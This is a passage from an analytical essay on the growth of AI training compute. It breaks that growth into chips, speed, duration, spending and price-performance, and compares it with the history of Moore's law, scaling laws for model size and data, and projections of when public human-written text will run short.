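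Buyers often wait when a better chip is close, which could also explain a weak quarter or two. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin, but had recorded no sales of them by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Shipments of Google's chips have already picked up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 reports that the computing power of the TPUs shipped by Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The next few quarters should make it easier to tell whether the slowdown is temporary or lasting.

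### Dividing the growth into factors

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, their speed, their utilisation and the duration of the run, so the growth factors of these four quantities also multiply. If a developer uses twice as many chips, each 1.5 times as fast, for the same time and at the same utilisation, training compute triples. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an analyst can assign each quantity a share of the total growth. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to each quantity for frontier models since 2018.

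| Factor | Growth factor | Share of growth* |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x a year | 41 per cent |
| Duration | 1.53x a year | 33 per cent |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x a year | 27 per cent |

*Author's calculation from the logarithms; the shares add to 101 because of rounding.*

The three factors multiply to 3.6x a year, but a direct fit to training compute gives 4.17x. Rising utilisation could account for part of the gap. Utilisation grew about 1.1x a year in the 22 models with an estimate, which would bring the product to 4.0x. Epoch AI attributes the gap mainly to missing data, because each factor is known for a different set of models. When it took only the models with all three values, multiplied the factors for each one and then fitted the trend, it got 4.27x, which was not significantly different from 4.17x.

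The shares also depend somewhat on which models and years are included. Among the top five models, the increase in the number of chips accounts for 48 per cent of the growth. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in speed per chip from 1.4x to 1.6x a year. The shares only divide up the growth that occurred, so they can't show whether developers would have bought more chips or stopped scaling sooner if chips had improved more slowly.

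The other useful division is in money:

training compute = cost of the chip time × computation per dollar

The second term grows with price-performance and utilisation, as long as chips keep losing value at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year and price-performance 1.49x. Multiplying the two gives 5.2x, close to the 5x growth in training compute. In logarithms, rising costs supply about three-quarters of the combined growth, which fits Epoch AI's conclusion that most of the growth since 2010 came from higher spending.

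Duration should not go into that product a second time. A run that lasts longer costs more, so the 3.5x already includes it. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, based on 38 models with an interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 leaves 2.5x a year for the cost of the chips in use at any moment, and the full product is 2.5 × 1.4 × 1.49 = 5.2. Someone who multiplied 3.5, 1.4 and 1.49 would get 7.3x and might go looking for a missing brake on growth. (Duration can't keep growing for ever, which affects projections.)

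The near-perfect match is partly luck. The 5x rate begins in 2020, but the 1.49x rate begins in 2023 and covers a period dominated by one large improvement in chips. In its work on training time, Epoch AI used a price-performance estimate of 1.35x, with an interval of 1.25x to 1.47x. With that figure the product is 4.7x, or 5.2x if utilisation also improves at 1.1x a year. All of these products fall within the interval of 4x to 6x. Agreement is also partly built in, because outsiders usually estimate a training run's cost from the number of chips it used and for how long.

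### A smooth total from uneven parts

Price-performance grew by an average of 49 per cent a year. It grew by 6 per cent a year up to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year once buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The first and last quarters alone give about 40 per cent a year (author's arithmetic), and the difference from 49 per cent is a sign that the points don't lie along a straight line.

Hardly any of the improvement in performance per dollar came from individual chips getting cheaper. In Epoch AI's figures, the H100's performance per dollar rose by 25 per cent over three years, and the GB200's by about 2 per cent in its first year on sale. The average rose because spending moved from the H100 to Blackwell chips such as the GB200. Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20 per cent in the last quarter of 2024 to 79 per cent a year later (author's arithmetic). However, Epoch AI assumes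 that most chips stay at one price while they are on sale, so its figures would miss later discounts.

Over the same years, growth in spending did the opposite. The table below adds up Epoch AI's quarterly figures, in constant 2025 dollars.

| | 2024 compared with 2023 | 2025 compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | 3.1x ($39 billion to $120 billion) | 1.6x ($120 billion to $196 billion) |
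| Price-performance | 1.23x | 1.91x |
| Computing power bought | 3.8x | 3.1x |

*Spending totals and computing power are the author's calculations.*

Growth in the bottom row slows only moderately, even though the share supplied by price-performance, measured in logarithms, rose from about 15 per cent in 2024 to 57 per cent in 2025. A chart of the total would show little sign of this shift. With the same spending but without Blackwell, the computing power bought in 2025 would have grown by well under 2x.

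Two features of the data affect the exact numbers. Coverage is wider from 2024, which adds something to the figures in the first column. This analysis also measures chips in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, which rates Blackwell higher than a count of 8-bit operations does. In H100-equivalents, Epoch AI puts the growth in new capacity from 2024 to 2025 at 2.7x. But the choice of chip unit can't explain why spending growth fell so far, because spending is measured in dollars.

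### Computing power and electrical power

The largest data centres are a simpler case of factors that grow at different rates. The seven-month doubling that Epoch AI finds in the computing power of the largest site since August 2024 means growth of 3.3x a year. For electrical power, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3x a year. Both can be true because

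computing power = electrical power × computing power per watt

and 3.3 divided by 2.3 leaves growth of 1.43x a year for efficiency. That is very close to the 40 per cent a year in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). OpenAI's own growth follows the same pattern, with electrical capacity up 3x a year in 2024 and 2025 and computing power up about 4x.

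This provides little independent confirmation. For most sites, Epoch AI estimates electrical power from satellite images, permits and company statements, then calculates computing power by assuming that the site runs its owner's usual chips at their known efficiency. The ratio between the two trends therefore mostly reflects the assumed efficiency. A few sites do provide an independent check, including Colossus 1 and 2, whose owner disclosed the types and numbers of chips.

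The seven-month figure is also uncertain. It comes from ten record-holding sites or expansions. When Epoch AI randomly varied their sizes and dates within plausible errors, the fitted growth ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year, which means doubling times of ten months to five. The slow end matches the rate for electrical power, so the proof that efficiency had risen comes from the chips' specifications, not from the two fitted rates alone.

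The record for compute at a single site has also risen unevenly. It stood at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and doubled the following February, when xAI expanded Colossus 1. It rose only from 470,000 to 490,000 between December 2025 and February 2026, then reached 690,000 in March. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2, at 1.5 million, until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site planned for January 2028, should have 3.7 million. Epoch AI calls this a return to trend, though the fitted line would be at about 5.3 million by then (author's arithmetic).

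Growth at the largest site can also be used to check the growth in training compute. Multiplying 3.3x by the 1.4x growth in training duration gives 4.6x a year, which agrees with the rate for frontier language models. But most of those models came out before August 2024, when the 3.3x estimate begins. Over the longer period from 2019 to 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5x a year. Including longer runs raises this to 3.5x, and including better utilisation raises it to 3.9x, slightly below the interval of 4x to 6x for training compute. Developers may also have given a larger share of their chips to a single run, which could explain part of the remaining gap.

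## What kinds of process produce constant growth, and can the curve tell them apart?

At least five kinds of process produce a straight line on a logarithmic axis. They differ in what would change the slope, but an analyst can't tell them apart from the line alone. Identifying the process takes other evidence, such as data on inputs, the response to a shock, firms' plans or the behaviour of the parts. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a computer chip, is a good test case because people in the industry wrote down much of what drove it.

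### Reinvestment in proportion to size

In the simplest process, a quantity grows in proportion to its own size:

dx/dt = rx

Growth at a constant rate r follows x(t) = x₀ × e^(rt), so the natural logarithm of x plotted against time is a straight line with slope r. A company grows this way if it spends a fixed share of its sales on new factories and each factory adds to sales at the same rate as the last. The slope changes if the company reinvests a different share or if new factories bring in less.

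Company accounts showing that investment follows sales would support this explanation. A shock would be a stricter test. If this explanation is right and a fire destroys half the factories, the company will resume growing at rate r from half its former size and never return to its old growth curve.

### Rising inputs with diminishing returns

Research often gets harder as a technology improves. Let A be the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and E the research effort that goes into improving it:

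dA/dt = c × A^(1−b) × E^l

Here c is a constant, *b* measures how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as A rises, and *l* measures how much extra effort helps. If *l* is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the progress, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A:

g_A = c × A^(−b) × E^l

For g_A to stay constant, A^(−b) × E^l must stay constant too. Its logarithm changes at the rate l × g_E − b × g_A, where g_E is the growth rate of effort. Setting that to zero gives the steady state:

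g_A = (l/b) × g_E

The technology improves at a constant rate as long as effort grows at a constant rate. If effort grows more slowly, the rate of improvement eventually falls in proportion.

The curve for A gives only g_A, which any number of combinations of *l*, *b* and g_E could produce. Adding data on effort gives the ratio *l*/*b*, but not *l* or *b* separately. Suppose A doubles every two years while effort grows 6.8 per cent a year, as economists have estimated for chips. Doubling every two years is a continuous rate of 35 per cent a year (ln 2 divided by 2), so *l*/*b* is about 5.1. Every row below fits these growth rates equally well.

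| *l* | *b* | Growth of A just after effort suddenly doubles | Time for growth of A to halve if effort stops rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 70 per cent a year | 15 years |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 59 per cent a year | 20 years |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 49 per cent a year | 29 years |

*Author's calculations. With constant effort, the growth rate after t years is g₀ / (1 + b × g₀ × t), where g₀ is the rate at the start.*

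A sudden change in effort would separate the three rows, which decades of steady growth can't do. An interruption would also distinguish this process from reinvestment. If research stopped for a year and then resumed at its planned level, A would grow faster than usual until it returned to its old path, because the easier discoveries would not yet have been made.

### Targets, successive technologies and separate factors

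Growth can also be steady because firms aim for it. If every chipmaker expects its rivals to double performance in two years, each will spend what it must to keep up. The slope then changes when firms adopt a new schedule, or when they can't afford or can't physically achieve the old one. Evidence for this process would include plans that firms made in advance and extra spending when they fall behind. In the research equation, by contrast, A catches up after a delay without extra spending.

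A fourth possibility is a succession of technologies. A single technology often follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as it nears a limit. If a successor takes over every T years and each one raises performance k-fold, the average growth factor is k^(1/T) a year. For example, tenfold gains every five years average about 1.6x a year. Growth slows if the next technology arrives late or brings a smaller gain. Plotting each technology separately would show the S-curves, which a chart of the best performance at each date can hide.

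The total may also be a product of several factors that grow for separate reasons. Those factors needn't grow steadily if they happen to offset one another, as spending and price-performance did for AI chips in 2024 and 2025. The slope changes when one factor speeds up or stops growing and the others don't offset it, so the analyst has to measure each factor.

More than one of these processes can operate at once. A company might reinvest its sales in research that gets steadily harder, and do so on a schedule that its competitors set.

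### Moore's own change of slope

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed from five data points that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled every year since 1959. He extended the line for another ten years, from about 60 components to about 60,000.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the growth in the number of components into factors. The number had doubled every year for sixteen years, an increase of about 65,000-fold. The trend had held well enough that someone only fitting a curve in 1975 would have kept extending it.

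| Factor | Increase, 1959 to 1975 | Share of growth* |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20x | 27 per cent |
| Finer lines and spacing | 32x | 31 per cent |
| "Device and circuit cleverness" | about 100x | 42 per cent |

*Author's calculation from the logarithms.*

Cleverness mostly meant using space that earlier designs had wasted, and little of that space was left. Intel's newest memory chips, built from charge-coupled devices (CCDs), already packed their components almost as tightly as possible. Moore thought cleverness could contribute another factor of four at most, and predicted that by the end of the decade doubling would take two years instead of one. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), he explained that he had rounded cleverness's share up to half. Without rounding, the other two factors alone would have given a doubling every 21 months (author's arithmetic).

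Moore was roughly right about the new slope but wrong about the date. CCD memories failed commercially because particles from their packaging could erase stored bits, and growth slowed immediately. Over the ten years to 1985, doubling every year would have produced a thousandfold increase, while doubling every two years produced a 32-fold one. Sixteen years of data on the total showed no sign of the change. Moore could predict it because he knew how each factor contributing to the total was progressing.

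The historical record is also less smooth than the famous chart. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) describes a series of laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he left out products that fell well short of what factories could make. Those products would have appeared below the line.

The unit changed as well. Using 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, Mollick found that transistors per square millimetre, which leaves out growth in chip area, doubled about every 26 months. Mollick also reports that each new generation of memory chips had four times the capacity of the last and arrived every two to three years, which is a doubling every 12 to 18 months (author's arithmetic). Whether Moore's law held at a given rate therefore depends on whether one measures transistor density or capacity per chip.

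### Eighteen times the research

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated that the research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8 per cent a year, a figure they kept in the published version (2020). If a fixed number of researchers could sustain a fixed growth rate, eighteen times the effort should have raised the rate eighteenfold. The rate stayed about the same, so they concluded that research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by the effort, had fallen by a factor of eighteen.

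Bloom and colleagues calculated the eighteenfold rise by adding up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment manufacturers, then dividing by the average wage of highly educated workers. It is therefore not a headcount, though people often describe it as one. The result depends on whose spending is included. Their narrowest measure for the whole industry rose 8-fold and their broadest 26-fold. Counting only Intel and AMD gives a 352-fold rise, mainly because Intel accounted for just 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971.

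Bloom and colleagues assumed the growth rate in their calculation. They used a doubling every two years for the whole period and plotted it as a flat line at 35 per cent. They correctly point out that any slowdown in Moore's law would strengthen their conclusion that productivity fell. But because they assumed a constant rate, their work can't serve as evidence that the rate stayed constant.

With *l* set to 1, their figures give a *b* of about 0.2 for chips, compared with 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, so further progress gets harder much more slowly in chips than elsewhere. Research productivity in chips has fallen fast because the research effort has grown fast. The industry-wide measures alone, which range from 8-fold to 26-fold, put *b* between 0.14 and 0.22 (author's arithmetic).

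The steady-state formula does not explain why research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was growing so fast that companies found the research worth its rising cost. Moore (2003), in *No exponential is forever*, similarly credits the industry's growth to a unique technology and "an extremely elastic market", where customers buy far more chips when the price falls.

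Reinvested revenue could have paid for much of the extra research. According to Moore's 2006 chapter, the industry's revenue grew a hundredfold between 1968 and 2004, or about 13 per cent a year before allowing for inflation (author's arithmetic). Better chips brought in more revenue, which paid for the larger research effort that the next improvement needed. A chart of transistor counts can't separate the effect of better chips on revenue from the effect of revenue on chip improvement.

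### Plans, competition and a missed target

Chipmakers also came to treat Moore's law as a schedule, though not at first. Moore told Mollick that he doubted anyone had planned their business around his 1975 forecast. He said the industry gradually recognised that a new generation of manufacturing technology arrived about every three years, and then deliberately tried to keep up that pace. According to Schubert's *Technology Roadmapping in der Halbleiterindustrie* (2007), the American industry association issued its first national roadmap, with a 15-year horizon, in 1994. That roadmap can't explain growth in the 1970s, even if the line looks much the same before and after 1994.

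The best evidence that expectations mattered is that companies sped up after learning the trend. Moore writes that once they realised their competitors were on a three-year cycle, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead. Component sizes then shrank faster. This change would not be expected if a fixed natural limit or a simple habit of reinvestment had set the pace.

Mollick describes how, around 1980, most American manufacturers were late with the 64K generation of memory chips because they had tried experimental techniques meant for the next one. When a few American firms dominated the market, a delay like this could hold back a whole generation. But Japanese companies had improved their existing designs and were ready nearly two years before the Americans, so the generation appeared on time. Competition had made the industry's pace less sensitive to the failure of any one group of firms.

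But a schedule can't overcome a physical limit. For decades, transistors' voltage and current shrank along with their size, so a chip could run faster without producing more heat per unit of area. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended in the mid-2000s, when leaking current kept engineers from lowering the voltage much further. Clock speeds (cycles per second) levelled off while transistor counts kept rising. The industry's roadmaps up to 2005 had projected far higher speeds, according to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online comment that compares successive editions. The same companies used the same planning process for both trends, but only the growth in transistor counts continued.

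The industry's last international roadmap gives another explanation for the long run of growth. In a passage reproduced in *Looking to the Future*, it says the trend lasted fifty years "by morphing from one scaling method to another", which describes a succession of S-curves. HPCwire reports that the roadmap predicted the traditional method, making features smaller, would stop being economical in 2021, but maintained that Moore's law would continue.

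Mollick's history supports them for the early years, when at least 11 families of circuit design competed and one after another proved unusable beyond a certain complexity. His account of photolithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon, supports them less. Engineers expected photolithography to reach its limit by the mid-1980s, and some firms spent heavily on replacements, but small improvements kept it in use for decades longer. If experts can misjudge the top of an S-curve by decades, it is hard to predict when a successor will be needed.

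### Is a straight line what one should expect?

Scott Alexander argued in *Is Science Slowing Down?* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) that the results of Bloom and colleagues should have surprised nobody. In his view, constant growth from exponentially rising inputs is the null hypothesis, what we should expect unless there is evidence against it.

Alexander reached this conclusion by asking what would happen if progress kept pace with the number of researchers. Economic growth of 2 per cent a year in 1930 would have become 50 per cent a year after a 25-fold increase in research. If ten founders of psychology had ten insights worthy of a textbook, today's hundred thousand psychologists would have to produce a hundred thousand such insights in a generation. His explanation for why progress hasn't kept pace is that the easiest discoveries come first.

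These examples are convincing evidence against one version of the research equation, in which *b* is 0 and *l* is 1, but they don't make a constant growth rate the default in general. With any positive *b*, the growth rate stays constant only if the inputs keep growing at a constant rate, and that steady input growth also needs an explanation.

Someone at a conference put a similar objection to Alexander, that the number of researchers can't rise exponentially for ever because eventually everyone would be a researcher. He replied that common sense has often been wrong about trend lines, and that a sceptic in 1970 would have laughed at the idea of a million transistors on a chip. Alexander accepts that trends sometimes break and that Moore's law seemed to be slowing. He also suggests that AI systems could one day supply the missing researchers, and admits he doesn't know why straight-line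 trends last.

This reply is weak because it relies on examples like Moore's law, which people remember because it lasted. Moore's 1975 speech describes another exponential trend, in the size of the silicon wafers that manufacturers cut into chips, and he expected the wafers to keep growing. A colleague later told him that his trend implied wafers 57 inches across by 2000, but in 2006 the industry was using wafers of 300 millimetres, or about 12 inches. Clock speeds also departed from their trend. To know how often exponential trends continue, one would need a list of them made before anyone knew the outcome.

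On the opposing view, growth that depends on rising inputs ends when they stop rising. Bloom and colleagues call this a "Red Queen" prediction, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run just to stay in place, and warn that slower growth in research could slow the economy. Moore saw such a limit in his own industry, where equipment costs were rising faster than revenue and would eventually exceed it if the trend continued. He told a conference in 2003, "No exponential is forever, but we can certainly delay 'forever,'" according to InternetNews' *Intel Co-Founder Wants to Delay 'Forever'*.

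The research equation suggests that constant growth would end gradually. With the chip figures and *l* equal to 1, holding research effort constant would lower the growth rate from 35 per cent a year to 26 per cent after five years and 17 per cent after fifteen (author's arithmetic). For the first few years, ordinary variation between products could hide the decline. Continued growth shortly after inputs level off is therefore weak evidence that the inputs were unimportant. A straight line is a sensible default only for as long as the inputs can keep growing.

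### Which processes fit AI compute?

The best-documented account of training compute explains its growth as the product of more chips, faster chips and longer runs. An analyst can therefore watch each factor for changes. If runs stopped getting longer, for instance, the factors' combined growth would fall from 3.6x a year to 2.4x (author's arithmetic), much as growth in chip complexity lost the contribution of clever design after 1975.

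Rising inputs are the other well-supported explanation, since higher spending supplied about three-quarters of the growth. A developer that spends twice as much on the same chips gets about twice the computing power, so this step doesn't have diminishing returns or an equivalent of *b*. Research gets harder at an earlier stage, in the design and manufacture of the chips. An explanation of the trend also needs to cover why companies kept raising their budgets, which can't be learned from the spending figures.

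Evidence for reinvestment would be that a developer's spending on compute follows the revenue from its earlier models. Investors' money complicates this test because it lets spending exceed revenue for as long as they keep providing it. A better test would be whether a developer with disappointing sales trains a smaller model than it had planned.

Price-performance jumped when buyers moved to Blackwell chips. This is some evidence of successive technologies, but one jump doesn't show that they follow each other regularly.

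The evidence for a shared target is weaker still. Companies announce large data centres years in advance, but a plan for one site doesn't commit anyone to a growth rate. If firms were trying to stay on a trend line, they would presumably try to prevent the lull that Epoch AI expects in the record for the largest site.

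## Why do model size and training data grow along with compute?

Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by training data, so it can't grow unless at least one of them does. But developers choose how much to increase each one, and their choices have changed several times since 2020.

The rule of thumb from the first section can be written as

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. It applies to a dense transformer, a language model that uses all its parameters on every token. Because the 6 is constant, the growth factors multiply:

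growth of C = growth of N × growth of D

If compute grows 5x a year and the number of parameters doubles, the number of tokens must grow 2.5x, because training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. Establishing this link requires no statistical test, but the same relationship would hold if all the growth went into parameters, or all of it into data.

### Two rules for dividing a budget

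Developers would like the division that gives the lowest error for a given amount of compute. Researchers look for it by training many small models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training compute-optimal large language models* (2022), used the form

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

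E is the error that no model can avoid. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. At the best division, one per cent more parameters would reduce the error by as much as one per cent more data. Combining that condition with C ≈ 6ND gives

N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^(1−a), where a = β/(α + β)

If β is larger than α, adding data quickly reduces the error due to limited data, so a little more data is enough and most of the new compute should go into parameters.

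Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI estimated *a* at 0.73 in *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at about 0.5, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. This is called the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained to test it. The table applies both rules to compute that grows 5x a year.

| Rule | Growth of parameters | Growth of data |
|---|---|---|
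| Kaplan (a = 0.73) | 3.2x a year, doubling in 7 months | 1.5x a year, doubling in 19 months |
| Chinchilla (a = 0.5) | 2.2x a year, doubling in 10 months | 2.2x a year, doubling in 10 months |

*Author's calculations. For example, 5^0.73 = 3.24 and 5^0.27 = 1.54.*

After three years, compute is 125 times larger under either rule, but models are 34 times larger under the first rule and 11 times larger under the second. A developer that switched rules would therefore change how fast model size grows without changing how fast compute grows.

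DeepMind's models show such a change. Gopher, published in December 2021, had 280 billion parameters and a dataset of 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla followed in March 2022 with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.3×10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.8×10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla. Model size fell by a factor of four in four months while compute hardly changed. This is much stronger evidence about the cause of a growth rate than a fitted line, because DeepMind held compute nearly constant and changed the rule for dividing it between model size and data.

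The rules explain the longer record less well. From GPT-1 in June 2018 to GPT-3 in May 2020, the number of parameters rose 1,500-fold and estimated compute about 17,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, larger models accounted for about 75 per cent of the growth in compute (author's arithmetic), close to the 73 per cent that Kaplan's rule implies. But Kaplan and colleagues published the rule only a few months before GPT-3, so it may describe what OpenAI was already doing as much as explain it. From GPT-3 to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, compute rose about 120-fold and the number of parameters only 2.3-fold. Larger models accounted for 17 per cent of that growth on the same scale, far below the 50 per cent that the Chinchilla rule implies.

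### Model size sped up, then stalled

Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* (2021), by Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón, covers 139 systems published since 1952. It reports that language models began growing faster somewhere between 2016 and 2018, when the doubling time of their size fell from about 18 months to between four and eight months. Elsewhere it gives an estimate, made by eye, of three to five months for the later period. Sevilla and colleagues say that their data only weakly support this change in growth rate, and that they tended to include large models built to test the limits of size.

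*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), a later study of 237 systems, found that the size of language models rose by seven orders of magnitude between 1950 and 2018 and by another five in the next four years. Epoch AI's summary of the research, published under the same title, gives four orders of magnitude for those four years. That is growth of 18x or 10x a year (author's arithmetic), and either rate is far faster than before 2018.

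Training compute had no matching break. In *Three Eras*, Sevilla and colleagues found that it doubled every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2016, and every 5.9 months after that for regular-scale models. But these figures cover every kind of AI, while the break in model size is in language models alone, whose compute was growing unusually fast after 2017 as they caught up with other fields. Much of the break therefore probably came from larger compute budgets for language models, rather than from developers putting more of each budget into parameters. Both scaling rules came too late to have caused it.

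Frontier models then became smaller. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, but that GPT-4o, a year later, had only about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. The companies had not published these sizes, so Erdil inferred them from how fast each model produced text and how much it cost to use. He warned that his figure for GPT-4o could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even at twice his estimate, GPT-4o would be less than a quarter the size of GPT-4.

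Erdil thought the decline would be temporary, and gave an 80 per cent chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026) reports the only broad estimate from 2026, by the consultancy Omdia. It found that the parameter counts of frontier models had grown only about 5 per cent a year since 2021, after rising more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. Since the leading companies seldom disclose model sizes, that figure must depend heavily on which models Omdia counted and how it estimated the undisclosed sizes.

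### How fast has training data grown?

Estimates for data differ as well. The table puts them beside those for model size.

| Quantity | Models | Period | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Language models | From 2016–2018 to 2021 | 2.8x to 8x a year* |
| Parameters | Frontier models (Omdia) | Since 2021 | 1.05x a year |
| Dataset size | About 80 large language models | 2010 to 2024 | 2.4x a year (95 per cent interval 1.9x to 3.0x*) |
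| Dataset size | Language models (Epoch AI) | 2010 to August 2025 | 3.7x a year |

*Author's conversions.*

The 2.4x estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024). Epoch AI's estimate of 3.7x a year means a doubling every 6.4 months. An earlier edition gave a doubling time of about seven months, judging by its title as cited in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a paper on an openly licensed dataset.

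The higher figure probably overstates growth in the largest datasets. Epoch AI's list contains many academic models from the 2010s that used small standard datasets, including eight with the same 930,000 datapoints. Every entry from 2024 onwards has more than a trillion. The fitted line therefore reflects both the growth of large datasets and the disappearance of small research models from the list. Dataset size grew 2.5x a year from GPT-3, with about 370 billion datapoints, to Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, with 36 trillion (author's arithmetic). One later entry, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, has 150 trillion, but the smaller gpt-oss model released the same day has 23 trillion, so the larger figure needs caution.

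Since C ≈ 6ND is close to an identity, any two of the growth rates for compute, parameters and data should predict the third. If compute grows 5x a year, Villalobos and colleagues' 2.4x for data implies 2.1x for parameters, which is close to the Chinchilla split. Omdia's 1.05x for parameters implies 4.8x for data. The two estimates can't both describe the same models over the same years. The rates come from different lists and periods, so an apparent match between them is no more informative than a mismatch. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives a current growth rate for training compute but none for parameters or dataset size.

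### Small models with a great deal of data

The Chinchilla rule minimises error for a given amount of training compute, but a popular model also has to answer users. Running it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If T is the number of tokens it processes for users over its lifetime, then

lifetime compute ≈ 6ND + 2NT

Once T is more than three times D, running the model takes more compute than training it did. A smaller model takes less compute to train and to run, and extra training data can make up for much of the lost quality. Developers call this overtraining. Erdil considers the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 one of the main reasons models shrank.

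Meta's Llama models are a clear example. Llama 2-70B, from July 2023, had 29 training tokens per parameter, and Llama 3-70B, nine months later, had 214, according to Epoch AI. Both have 70 billion parameters. The number of tokens rose 7.5-fold, and by the 6ND formula compute rose by the same factor. (Epoch AI's own compute estimates rise nearly tenfold.)

Let r be the number of tokens per parameter. Then

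D = √(rC/6) and N = √(C/(6r))

If r, the ratio of training data to parameters, stays constant, both grow with the square root of compute, whether r is 20 or 200. A one-time change in r shifts both trends once, and then they continue at their old rates. Data keeps growing faster than parameters only if r keeps rising. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in models whose parameters anyone can download, the ratio grew 3.1x a year from 2022 to 2025, and that recent ones had 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. If a developer's ratio grew at that rate while its compute grew 5x a year, its data would grow √(5 × 3.1) = 3.9x a year and its parameters √(5/3.1) = 1.3x (author's arithmetic).

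That pattern is unlikely to last long. The ratio is now about 400 tokens per parameter, twenty times the Chinchilla ratio, and another three years of growth at 3.1x per year would take it to about 12,000. Erdil expects limits to what very small models can do, even with excellent data.

### Compute that 6ND misses

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one. They are divided into parts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Their training compute therefore depends on their active parameters, the ones used for a given token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active. For its training on 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.4×10^24. Using total parameters instead would give a result 18 times too high (author's arithmetic).

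Total parameter count has therefore become a poor guide to training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, about 2.5 times as many as Llama 3.1-405B, but took less than a tenth of the compute to train. It was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which is 15.5 per parameter or 484 per active parameter, so it looks slightly undertrained when all parameters are counted and heavily overtrained when only active ones are.

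Dataset size can also differ from D. It counts each distinct datapoint once, while D counts a datapoint every time the model trains on it (Our World in Data, 2026). Training for four passes over the same text instead of one quadruples D, and therefore compute, without changing the dataset's size.

The 6ND formula doesn't count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training data produced by AI models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on text from a model with a trillion, and keeps one generated token in five. Training on each kept token takes 6×10^11 FLOP, but generating it and the four discarded tokens takes 10^13, about 17 times as much (author's arithmetic, with invented figures).

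Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score, further weakens the link between compute and the growth of models and datasets. The model produces its own training text, so developers can use more compute on a fixed set of problems by allowing more attempts at each one. Even discarded attempts use compute. If a growing share of the compute in frontier training goes to reinforcement learning, total compute can keep growing at the same rate without larger models or more human writing.

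### When will public human text run short?

The revised estimate by Villalobos and colleagues is still the one researchers cite, for instance in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026). It starts from about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each, at about four bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they get a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then assume that 10 to 40 per cent of the text is good enough for training, and that training on it repeatedly can be equivalent to having up to five times as much text. This gives a usable stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*.

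"Will we run out of data?" projects that the largest training datasets will match the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Overtraining by a factor of five would bring the date forward by about a year. Using private messages and social media could delay it by roughly a year and a half, but would violate people's privacy, and no single company holds all of that data.

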